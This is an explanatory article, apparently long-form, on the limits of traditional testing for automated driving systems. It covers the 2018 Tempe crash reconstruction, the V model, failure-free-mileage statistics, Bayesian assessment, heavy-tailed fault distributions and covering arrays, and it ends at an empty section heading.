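# Why traditional testing misses hidden dependencies and rare failures in autonomous vehicle software

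## What the software does and what its tests are meant to show

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. Sensors measure the surroundings many times a second, software uses the measurements to plan a path, and the motor, steering and brakes carry out the plan. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driverless taxi company had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, and they covered more than four million miles a week.

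Before a company deploys a driverless vehicle, its engineers test the parts separately, then together, then the whole vehicle. Carmakers developed most of these methods for cars with human drivers. Critics argue that the methods miss undocumented dependencies between parts, and failures so rare that a test programme will probably never encounter them. Judging that argument requires a rough understanding of how the software turns sensor data into actions such as braking.

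### One pedestrian, from radar to brakes

One of the most detailed public records of an ADS at work comes from a fatal crash. One night in March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's logs to reconstruct what the software computed from moment to moment. Uber later changed the design, and newer systems differ in many details, but the order in which the software performed its steps is still typical.

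The SUV carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives distances in every direction. Radar does the same with radio waves, and cameras detect things the other two cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light. The mix has not changed much since. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for its sixth-generation system.

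To combine these measurements, the software needs a time stamp for each reading and a calibration, which is a record of each sensor's position and angle on the vehicle. At 44 mph a car covers about a metre in 50 milliseconds, so two sensors whose clocks differ by that much will place the same lamp post about a metre apart. If a sensor has turned one degree from its recorded angle, the software will misplace an object 60 metres away by about as much. Uber had recalibrated the SUV's sensors days before the crash.

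Sensor fusion merges the sensors' readings into one estimate of the surroundings. Uber's software sorted each detected object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, "other") and tracked it by linking successive detections to work out its speed and heading. It predicted each object's path from its class and track. An object classed as a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane, while an "other" object would stay where it was. The planner looked for a route clear of all the predicted paths, and the control software converted that route into steering, throttle and braking.

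In Tempe, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, it used lidar data to reclassify her as "other" and predicted that she would not move. It then switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times before classifying her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds. Each switch erased her tracking history, so the software had to predict her movement afresh. It predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane, and neither prediction put her in the SUV's path. At 1.5 seconds, the software classified her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle fully in the SUV's path, and steering around her was no longer possible.

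Avoiding the woman now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's design. The software suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had intended, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and no alert sounded until that second had passed. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

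The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its sensors detected the woman in good time, and its braking logic worked as designed. The problem was how the stages interacted. Each time the system changed its classification of her, the prediction stage discarded her history, which delayed the prediction. The pause before braking then made that delay more harmful. The design also made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

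Newer systems divide the work differently. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one learned model that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, another that interprets unusual scenes from camera images, and a decoder that uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths. A separate validation layer checks those paths. The stages pass along readable objects (a cyclist, a lane) and "embeddings", lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. An engineer can write a requirement for a cyclist's position, but it is much less clear what a requirement for an embedding would look like.

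### The map, the vehicle and the people on the line

The software also relies on a map, the vehicle's position and a planned route, which are easy to overlook as inputs. Uber's system ran only on routes the company had already mapped, and it located the SUV by matching sensor data to the map. It started every plan from the mapped route, so the SUV was already slowing a little before the crash for a right turn ahead. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likewise treats the map as one more input, most useful where visibility is poor.

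The driving system runs on a vehicle that has its own limits and software. Volvo had built a pedestrian-avoidance system into the SUV, which switched off automatically during Uber's tests. Waymo (2026) fits one driving system to different vehicles, including the Ojai and the Hyundai Ioniq 5, so each new model brings a new boundary between the driving software and the vehicle.

Waymo also has about 70 remote agents on duty at a time. They answer questions from the vehicles, and the company says the ADS may reject their advice. They have no part in split-second braking. In January 2026, a nine-year-old ran out in front of a Waymo car in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her. After the collision, the remote agent called 911 and directed the car to the kerb, according to the preliminary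 findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Slower driving decisions can depend on remote staff. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Tests of the software alone would not include the agent's answer. Outsiders also can't tell how much the cars depend on such answers, because all seven companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* declined to disclose how often remote staff help.

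### Traditional testing and the V model

Traditional testing checks individual components, their interfaces and the whole vehicle against written requirements, and engineers judge the results by pass rates, code coverage and miles driven. In a unit test, engineers run one component alone. For example, they might feed the tracker a series of positions and check the speed it calculates. Interface tests connect components and check that each one delivers data in the format, units and timing that the next one needs. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real onboard computer, sometimes with real brakes or steering attached, receives artificial signals from a simulator. Closed-track tests put the complete vehicle among dummies and staged traffic. Road tests come last, at first with a safety operator aboard.

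Practitioners still work roughly this way. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that nearly all participants described "in-the-loop" tests at levels from model to vehicle. They valued proving grounds for testing real sensors under controlled conditions, and public roads for situations that simulation may not represent well enough. Many also replay recorded drives or use scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose traffic situations, usually simulated, instead of waiting to meet them on the road.

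These tests follow the V model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, splitting the project into subsystems and components and setting requirements for each. They then work up the right arm, testing from units to the finished system and checking each level against the requirements at the same height on the left. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this the common model in the car industry, and ISO 26262, the industry's functional-safety standard, builds on it.

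The scheme helps engineers trace a failed test to a particular document and part, and notice any requirement that has no test. But a pass shows only that the behaviour matched the requirement under the conditions of the test. For example, a unit test written to Uber's design could have checked that the predictor discarded an object's history when the object's class changed, and the predictor would have passed.

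Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, named five areas in which the V model is hard to apply to driverless cars. The first is the absence of a driver. Safety engineering for ordinary cars can count on a person to brake or steer when a component fails. Without that person, the ADS has to handle its own errors and the vehicle's faults.

The next difficulty is that the V model starts from a statement of what the system must do, and the requirements for a city street are too complex for anyone to write down completely. A test plan based on those requirements misses whatever they leave out, such as the pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

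Some algorithms are also non-deterministic, so the same test can produce different behaviour on different runs, for instance because a planner samples candidate paths at random. In such cases, a single pass is weak evidence, and engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure to find its cause.

Inductive learning, in which software generalises from examples, leaves the tests on the right arm of the V without a written specification to check against. No document states which pattern of lidar points makes a bicycle. More generally, Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, contrasts traditional systems, which people trust because of engineering evidence, with learned ones, whose behaviour emerges from millions of parameters that nobody set by hand.

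The last area is fail-operational behaviour. Cruise control can switch off when it detects a fault, but a driverless car on a freeway has to keep driving with whatever still works until it can stop safely. Engineers must therefore test its degraded states as well as its normal one.

Koopman and Wagner did not propose abandoning the V model. They suggested deploying in phases, under gradually wider conditions, and using fault injection, the deliberate introduction of defects to see how the system responds. They also wanted to separate the complex driving functions from a simpler safety monitor, to which existing methods could apply. Waymo's validation layer resembles that arrangement, but the company describes the layer as AI-based too, so how far traditional methods can verify it is an open question.

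### Terms

Engineers use several of the words in this debate loosely. The table fixes them, with Tempe as the example where it serves.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect in the system | Uber's software discarded an object's track whenever its class changed. |
| Failure | The wrong behaviour that a fault causes when conditions trigger it | The SUV drove on at over 40 mph as a woman walked into its lane. |
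| Hidden dependency | A way in which one part relies on another that no specification or interface states | Sensor fusion works only while two clocks agree to within a few milliseconds, and no document says so. |
| Interaction failure | A failure that parts or conditions cause in combination, though each part may work as specified on its own | Unsteady classes, lost tracks and the braking pause together left the SUV no time to stop. |
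| Operational design domain (ODD) | The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers design an ADS | Uber's tests in Tempe kept to mapped routes and 45 mph, and excluded heavy rain and snow. |
| Operational profile | The probability with which each situation occurs in actual use | A one-day count near the crash site found 66 pedestrians, on a road that carried about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. |
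| Coverage | The share of some listed set that the tests have exercised | Tests that run 90 of a program's 100 branches have 90% branch coverage. |

The pedestrian count also shows how unreliable an operational profile can be. A musical event took place nearby that day, and the NTSB thought the usual number was smaller, possibly much smaller.

### Three claims, and two things a test can do

People who say that testing cannot make driverless cars safe may mean any of three things.

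Situations on the road vary in weather, light, speed, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. Twenty such conditions with five values each give about 95 trillion combinations, and tests with a high coverage score can leave nearly all of them untried.

Sifakis puts the failure rate that safety-critical systems must meet at around 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. A year of driving by a test fleet without such a failure gives little evidence of whether the true rate is that low or ten times higher, because telling the two apart would take far more miles than an ordinary test programme covers.

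Sanghi (2026), in *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles*, argues that a replayed drive preserves only one order of events and that simulators usually run with cleaner timing than a vehicle does. On the road, clock drift, vibration, heat and a busy computer occur together, and parts that worked separately start to interfere with one another. Sanghi is a software engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicles at Cyngn, Cruise and Argo AI, and the article draws on experience but gives no failure counts. If the claim is right, a larger budget buys more combinations and more miles, but extra runs on the same bench still lack the conditions found on the road.

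Tests can also be used for two different purposes, finding failures and estimating how often they will occur, and a method may be good for one and useless for the other. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares test methods on similar grounds and concludes that many fall short because some do not detect failures quickly, cheaply and comprehensively, and others give results whose validity nobody can estimate accurately.

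If situation *i* occurs *p<sub>i</sub>* times per mile and the ADS fails in it with probability *f<sub>i</sub>*, the failure rate per mile is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>* over all situations. Suppose a simulator runs 10,000 versions of a sudden cut-in and the car crashes in 300. Those 300 crashes are valuable for engineers to study, but the 3% crash rate applies only to the simulated cut-ins. If such cut-ins happen once in a million miles, and the simulated versions resemble the real ones, the situation adds about one crash in 33 million miles. If the engineers chose the versions because they were hard, this estimated rate is too high.

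According to the claim about number, most of the *f<sub>i</sub>* will never be measured, and according to the claim about settings, the measured ones may be wrong for a real vehicle. Road testing avoids both problems by sampling the whole sum directly, but it takes a great many miles and reveals little about which fault to repair.

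## How many failure-free miles a safety claim needs

The number of road-test miles needed depends on the claim a company wants to support. The easiest case to calculate, and the most favourable, is the one in which the fleet never fails.

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails in any given mile, where a failure might be a crash, an injury or a death. The probability that the system completes one mile without failing is 1 − *p*. If every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects another, the probability that it completes *n* miles without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *p* is almost exactly *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>.

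To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* per mile, testers must drive far enough without a failure that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. The chance of no failures in *n* miles is *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For example, showing that the rate is below one failure per million miles takes about three million miles without a failure.

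Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to deaths on American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died in nearly three trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

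The required mileage depends on the confidence level. It rises to about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to about 64 million at 50%, a level Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts for components. One death during the test raises the total needed to support the same claim at 95% confidence to about 435 million miles.

The 275-million-mile test is designed so that a system only as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing. A system 20% safer than a human driver has a 9% chance, and even one that is ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

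### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths on average, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 2.4. Nobody could use a single death count to tell whether the fleet was safer. The expected gap grows in proportion to the miles driven, while the random scatter in the count grows only with their square root, so the gap eventually stands out, but only after much more driving.

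After five billion miles, the expected counts are 54 deaths for human drivers and 43 for the safer fleet, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 for the fleet's count. The gap of 11 is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 95% level. But a fleet that is 20% safer would produce a significant result only half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving by their 100 cars. A fleet that was 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

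They also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its own death rate to within 20%. That requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers. The table also gives their results for more frequent events.

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
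|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, from a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Crashes are common enough that a company can count them in a practical test programme. Using them to predict deaths is harder, because a fleet could have far fewer minor collisions than human drivers but just as many fatal ones.

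In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, one contributor asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars, and proposed 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year. At 25 mph, that fleet would cover 275 million miles in under six months and 8.8 billion in about 14 years. The contributor is right that a larger fleet would take less time. At the four million miles a week that Waymo's taxis covered in early 2026, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, though 11 billion would still take over 50 years. But Waymo's taxis are already in service. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not collect the evidence *before* releasing the cars, and a bigger fleet doesn't change that unless a company first builds it purely for testing.

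### The same arithmetic in aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier, with even lower required failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control program whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10<sup>−9</sup>. The program reads new inputs *K* times a second. If it mishandles each input with probability *p*, the probability that it has failed by time *t* is 1 − *e*<sup>−*Ktp*</sup>, the same formula with inputs in place of miles. At ten inputs a second, the program can mishandle no more than about one input in 360 trillion if it is to stay within that limit.

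A program that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours before failing. Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that testers running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, but started from the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour. Such a low limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

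Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an observer who knew nothing about the failure rate at the start should believe after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. On their model, the probability that the software runs for a further *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). A clean record of 1,000 hours therefore gives even odds of another 1,000, and even odds of a billion hours require a billion clean hours first. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting with strong beliefs. In their example, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts 1,000 hours, so the observer practically has to believe the software meets the target before the test begins.

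Koopman and Wagner arrived at the same billion hours for cars. They imagined a million vehicles that each drive for an hour a day. If society tolerates one catastrophic computer failure in that fleet every 1,000 days, the mean time between such failures must be 10<sup>9</sup> hours. At 25 mph, that is 25 billion miles, and by the 3/*p* rule a company would need 75 billion failure-free miles to demonstrate it. This target is about 270 times stricter than the human death rate of one death in 3.7 million hours at the same speed. Estimates of the miles needed therefore differ by a factor of hundreds depending on whether the target comes from human drivers or from aviation.

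In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>, though later writers often cited them as having done so. They said cheap computing had moved the limit by making very long simulated tests possible. In their view, this shifts the doubt to other questions, such as whether the simulator and the code that marks each run as a pass or a fail can be trusted. They thought the basic message of their earlier paper still held.

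### Constant risk, unchanged software, unchanged roads

The formula *n* = 3/*p* rests on assumptions that driverless cars break in several ways, and most of the corrections make the task harder.

Risk varies from mile to mile, but *p* is the average if the test fleet meets each condition about as often as the cars in service will. If the proportions differ, the test can give the wrong rate. Suppose a fleet causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in dry daylight and 5 per 100 million on wet nights. A company that tests only in dry daylight will find the system twice as safe as a human driver. If a fifth of the service miles are on wet nights and the rest are in dry daylight, the true rate is 1.4, which is worse than a human driver's.

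Failures may also not be independent from one mile to the next, for several reasons that Salako and Zhao (2022) list in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a run of consecutive mistakes, and one error can corrupt the software's internal state and make further errors likely. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so one storm could affect many of them at once. If deaths came in clusters of ten at the same average rate, the clusters would be ten times rarer than single deaths, and ruling them out would take ten times as many failure-free miles (2.75 billion instead of 275 million).

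Salako and Zhao found that treating the miles as independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes far too optimistic. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system, and who suspects that its results are correlated, can eventually become *less* confident as the failure-free record grows, because a very long run of successes may begin to suggest that conditions were persistently easy.

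Companies also keep changing the software. Koopman (2025), in the same mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, pointed out that every update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. If a fleet covers four million miles a week and its engineers count only the miles on the current version, a week without a death supports a claim of fewer than 75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is nearly 70 times the human rate.

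Most updates leave much of the system unchanged, so discarding all the old miles is too severe. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm a bad repair can do has no upper limit, so keeping all the old miles is too generous. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues offer one defence of pooling the miles. They suggest, as a first approximation, that the failure rate of the whole vehicle may remain roughly constant while the learned parts change, if a separate safety subsystem catches most errors and stays the same across updates. They also model changes in the failure rate by having the assessor state beliefs about how the old rate relates to the new one.

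Littlewood and Strigini observed that a program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that no method existed to predict it in one environment from tests in another. Roads raise the same difficulty, because a company may enter a new city, and junctions, roadworks and drivers' habits change even in a familiar one.

The human benchmark also varies. Kalra and Paddock treated the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as exactly known, which lowers the required mileage, but the American rate was 1.73 in 1994. The rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Excluding them lowers the benchmark and raises the mileage needed to show that a car matches it. Koopman warned that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their cars' driving in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones.

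### Starting from prior confidence

These calculations count only failure-free miles as evidence. Engineers have other evidence about a system before it reaches the road, and the main reply to the RAND calculation is a method for including that evidence without overstating it.

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can fully justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a goal *ε* for the failure rate and a probability *θ* that the system already meets it. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

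For a test with no failures, the least favourable prior is simple. It puts the whole probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε*, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean record. After *n* clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is therefore at least

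*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

provided that *p* is greater than *ε*.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) worked through the RAND example in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. In it, a company wants 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, so *p* is 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per mile. Its engineering goal is a system 100 times safer, so *ε* is 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, and the company is 90% confident that it has met that goal.

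Before the test, the odds that the system meets the goal are 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the failure-free miles only need to multiply the odds by about 2.1. A system that meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a failure, compared with 47% for a system that fails at the human rate. The ratio of these chances is 2.1, so 69 million miles are enough.

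The reduction from 275 million miles comes entirely from the prior. With a prior confidence of 50%, the formula requires 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's answer. With 10%, it requires 476 million, and with 95% it requires none, because the company starts with the confidence that the miles were meant to establish.

Kalra and Paddock's 95% confidence describes the test, which a system that fails at the human rate would pass only 5% of the time. The Bayesian 95% is instead the probability, given the prior and the miles driven, that the system is at least as safe as a human driver.

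To justify a prior confidence of 90% in a rate near 10<sup>−10</sup>, Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, mathematical verification and, above all, a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without relying on machine learning. They would base the confidence figure on how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults in long use.

That history would be very hard to collect. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. Here a success is a driving system that kills no more than 1.09 people per ten billion miles. Confirming one such system by the 3/*p* rule requires 27.5 billion miles without a death, which would take Waymo's fleet more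 than 130 years at its early-2026 pace.

Evidence about a simple safety subsystem is easier to get, but it covers less. A verified stopping routine doesn't help if the software that feeds it misjudges the hazard, as happened in Tempe. The 90% in the example is best read as an illustration of the method, not as an estimate that any company has justified.

The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal *ε*, however many failure-free miles the vehicle drives, because the assessor never said how probable a lower rate was. Claims only slightly weaker than the goal require a great deal of driving. With the same 90% prior, showing that the rate is no more than 10% above *ε* takes about 69 billion failure-free miles, compared with 25 billion under the ordinary formula. But the method needs little driving when the stakes are low. For an inspection vehicle on an offshore rig, with a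 goal of 10<sup>−4</sup> failures per mile and a claim of 10<sup>−3</sup>, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough.

### What happens after a failure

Real fleets have failures, and an assessor needs to know what kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when the records omit this. Its example is a safety monitor that decides, many times per trip, whether to allow the vehicle's plan or intervene. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it was wrong.

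Until the monitor makes a mistake, all versions of the calculation require the same number of correct decisions, whether or not they distinguish between types of error. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence, and then made an error. An assessor who ignored the type of error would need roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain that confidence, while one who took it into account would need about ten trillion.

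The gap arises because a good monitor might almost never make one kind of mistake. If an assessor believes that missed dangers are practically impossible in a monitor that meets its target, a single missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet it. In the most extreme case, where the assessor has set a minimum for the total error rate but not for each type of error, one error reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and further success cannot restore it.

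These results concern hypothetical decisions by one component, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them into miles or injuries. The results do give reason to doubt that an assessor who uses a cautious method on incomplete records will get a cautious answer. Salako and Muhammad also repeat the earlier warning about correlation, using a different model. If the assessor has any doubt that successive decisions are independent, guaranteed confidence rises with the first clean results but eventually falls towards zero as more accumulate.

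### Many rare faults

The calculations so far concern the total failure rate, regardless of how many faults produce it. The number of faults matters a great deal to engineers trying to lower that rate by repairing them.

Two hypothetical systems each fail once per 100,000 miles. One has 10 faults that each cause a failure once per million miles, and the other has 1,000 faults that each cause a failure once per 100 million miles. Engineers drive each system for five million miles, see about 50 failures in each, and then perfectly repair every fault they have seen.

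Suppose two systems each fail once per 100,000 miles, one because of 10 equally likely faults and the other because of 1,000. Engineers test each system for 5 million miles and repair every fault they find. A fault that causes failures at a rate *r* per mile has probability *e*<sup>−*rM*</sup> of not appearing in a test of *M* miles. For each fault in the 10-fault system, that probability is 0.7%, so the engineers have most likely found all of them. On average, that system will now fail about once in 15 million miles, a 150-fold improvement. In the 1,000-fault system, each fault had a 95% chance of not appearing. The engineers have repaired about 49 faults, roughly five times as many as in the first system, but the system still fails about once per 105,000 miles. They would have to test it for 500 million miles to get the same 150-fold improvement.

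Before the repairs, a mileage test could not have distinguished the two systems, because their overall failure rates were the same. They differed in how often failures repeated. Each fault in the 10-fault system caused about five of its 50 failures, while nearly every failure in the other system came from a different fault. Continuing to find new kinds of failure during testing is therefore a bad sign, even if the total is falling.

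Koopman (2018) made this argument with larger numbers. In his example, two systems each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and each drives a billion test miles. The first system has 100 possible surprises, so its engineers see each one about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second has 100,000, so its engineers see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning that much of the total risk comes from a very large number of individually rare events.

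Butler and Finelli had found a similar obstacle in aircraft software, even when each repair brought a large improvement. In the experiment they drew on, programmers removed bugs one by one, and the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but waiting for the 23rd bug alone to appear would take 340,000 years.

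Whether driving has a heavy tail is an empirical question, and Koopman puts a question mark after the phrase on his own slide. The best numerical evidence in this literature comes from older, conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system, where total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. For cars, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that if hazards follow a heavy-tailed pattern, engineers cannot ignore the chance that substantial risk remains after deployment.

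The argument also depends on each repair removing only one surprise. Engineers who see one pedestrian in an unusual costume can train the software on a thousand different costumes, which may remove many faults they never saw. In *heavy tail ceiling problem for av* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from observed cases will help, but doubts that it will be enough. He thinks vehicles must also detect when they have met something unfamiliar, so that they can stay safe without understanding it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he gives remote staff an important role in this, but says the industry needs to take their effectiveness more seriously. A vehicle that detects an unfamiliar situation can stop or ask for help even if its engineers never listed that situation, but this safeguard fails when the software misinterprets a situation with high confidence.

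## Why coverage measures leave combinations untested

Engineers can list the conditions that might matter and test combinations of them, usually in simulation, instead of waiting for rare situations to occur on the road. What a coverage score shows depends on which conditions they listed and how many they combined, so a high score isn't necessarily a substitute for billions of miles of driving.

The 20 conditions in the earlier example, with five values each, could be simulator parameters such as rain, daylight, road type, the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Running all 95 trillion (9.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) complete combinations at one test per second would take three million years.

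Instead of testing every full combination of parameter values, testers can try every pair of values, such as heavy rain with darkness. Twenty parameters with five values each give 4,750 pairs (190 pairs of parameters × 25 pairs of values). For groups of four parameters, the total is about 3 million combinations (4,845 × 625).

### Testing every pair or every four

A single test sets all 20 parameters, so it covers 190 of the 4,750 pairs. Testers use this to build a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any *t* parameters appears at least once. The array below covers all 12 pairs for three two-valued parameters in four tests, instead of the eight needed to test every full combination.

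| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | None |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Crossing |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Crossing |
| 4 | Night | Wet | None |

None of the four tests includes a pedestrian crossing a wet road at night. A car that fails only when all three conditions occur together would pass all four.

For the simulator with 20 parameters of five values each, an array that covers every pair needs at least 25 tests. An array that covers every group of four needs at least 625, because any four parameters have 625 combinations of values and each test includes only one of them. Mathematicians can build a four-way array with 1,865 tests. Automatic tools need more tests relative to the minimum. For 20 parameters with six values each, the theoretical minimum is 1,296 tests, but *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists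 a program-generated array of 6,015. Running even 6,015 tests is practical in simulation.

The test set has only 1,865 tests because it leaves out many larger combinations. It includes every four-way combination, but at most 12% of the six-way combinations and about one in 51 billion of the complete ones.

The guarantee also depends on how engineers define a parameter, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If rain and daylight are separate parameters, an array can reach 100% pairwise coverage without testing heavy rain, darkness and high speed together. If engineers merge rain and daylight into one "visibility" parameter with 25 values, 100% pairwise coverage requires testing that combination, but the array then needs at least 125 tests.

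### Failures that needed at most six conditions

The case for covering arrays rests on records of past failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a fault that requires two conditions, appearing only when an altitude setting is zero and a volume is below 2.2.

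Kuhn and his co-authors analysed 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data management system and compared the results with earlier studies of other software, including medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. In the browser and server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the failures. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, that limit has since held, with few if any exceptions, across thousands of failure reports.

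NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure in a system needs more than *t* conditions, then testing every *t*-way combination is in some sense as good as testing everything. NIST adds that this does not guarantee finding all defects. Six-way coverage of the 20 parameters would take at least 15,625 tests, and probably several times as many in practice.

Some driverless-car failures fit the rule. Waymo issued a recall after one of its cars hit a utility pole, and four conditions had to occur together to cause that failure. A four-way array would have included that combination if the engineers had thought to make each condition a parameter.

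The counts behind the rule are uncertain, however. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs many conditions is hard to reproduce and explain, so the other 233 recalls may include a higher proportion of such failures. The browser and server data may instead overstate how many conditions some failures needed, because the researchers counted doubtful conditions when a report was unclear.

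All these systems were also conventional software. The one closest to an ADS was Remote Agent, which planned spacecraft operations without human help on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission. Tests of every pair of input values found over 80% of the correctness and convergence bugs in its planning software, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. That study did not examine how many conditions had to combine to trigger the remaining bugs.

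#### Timing, continuous values and learned components

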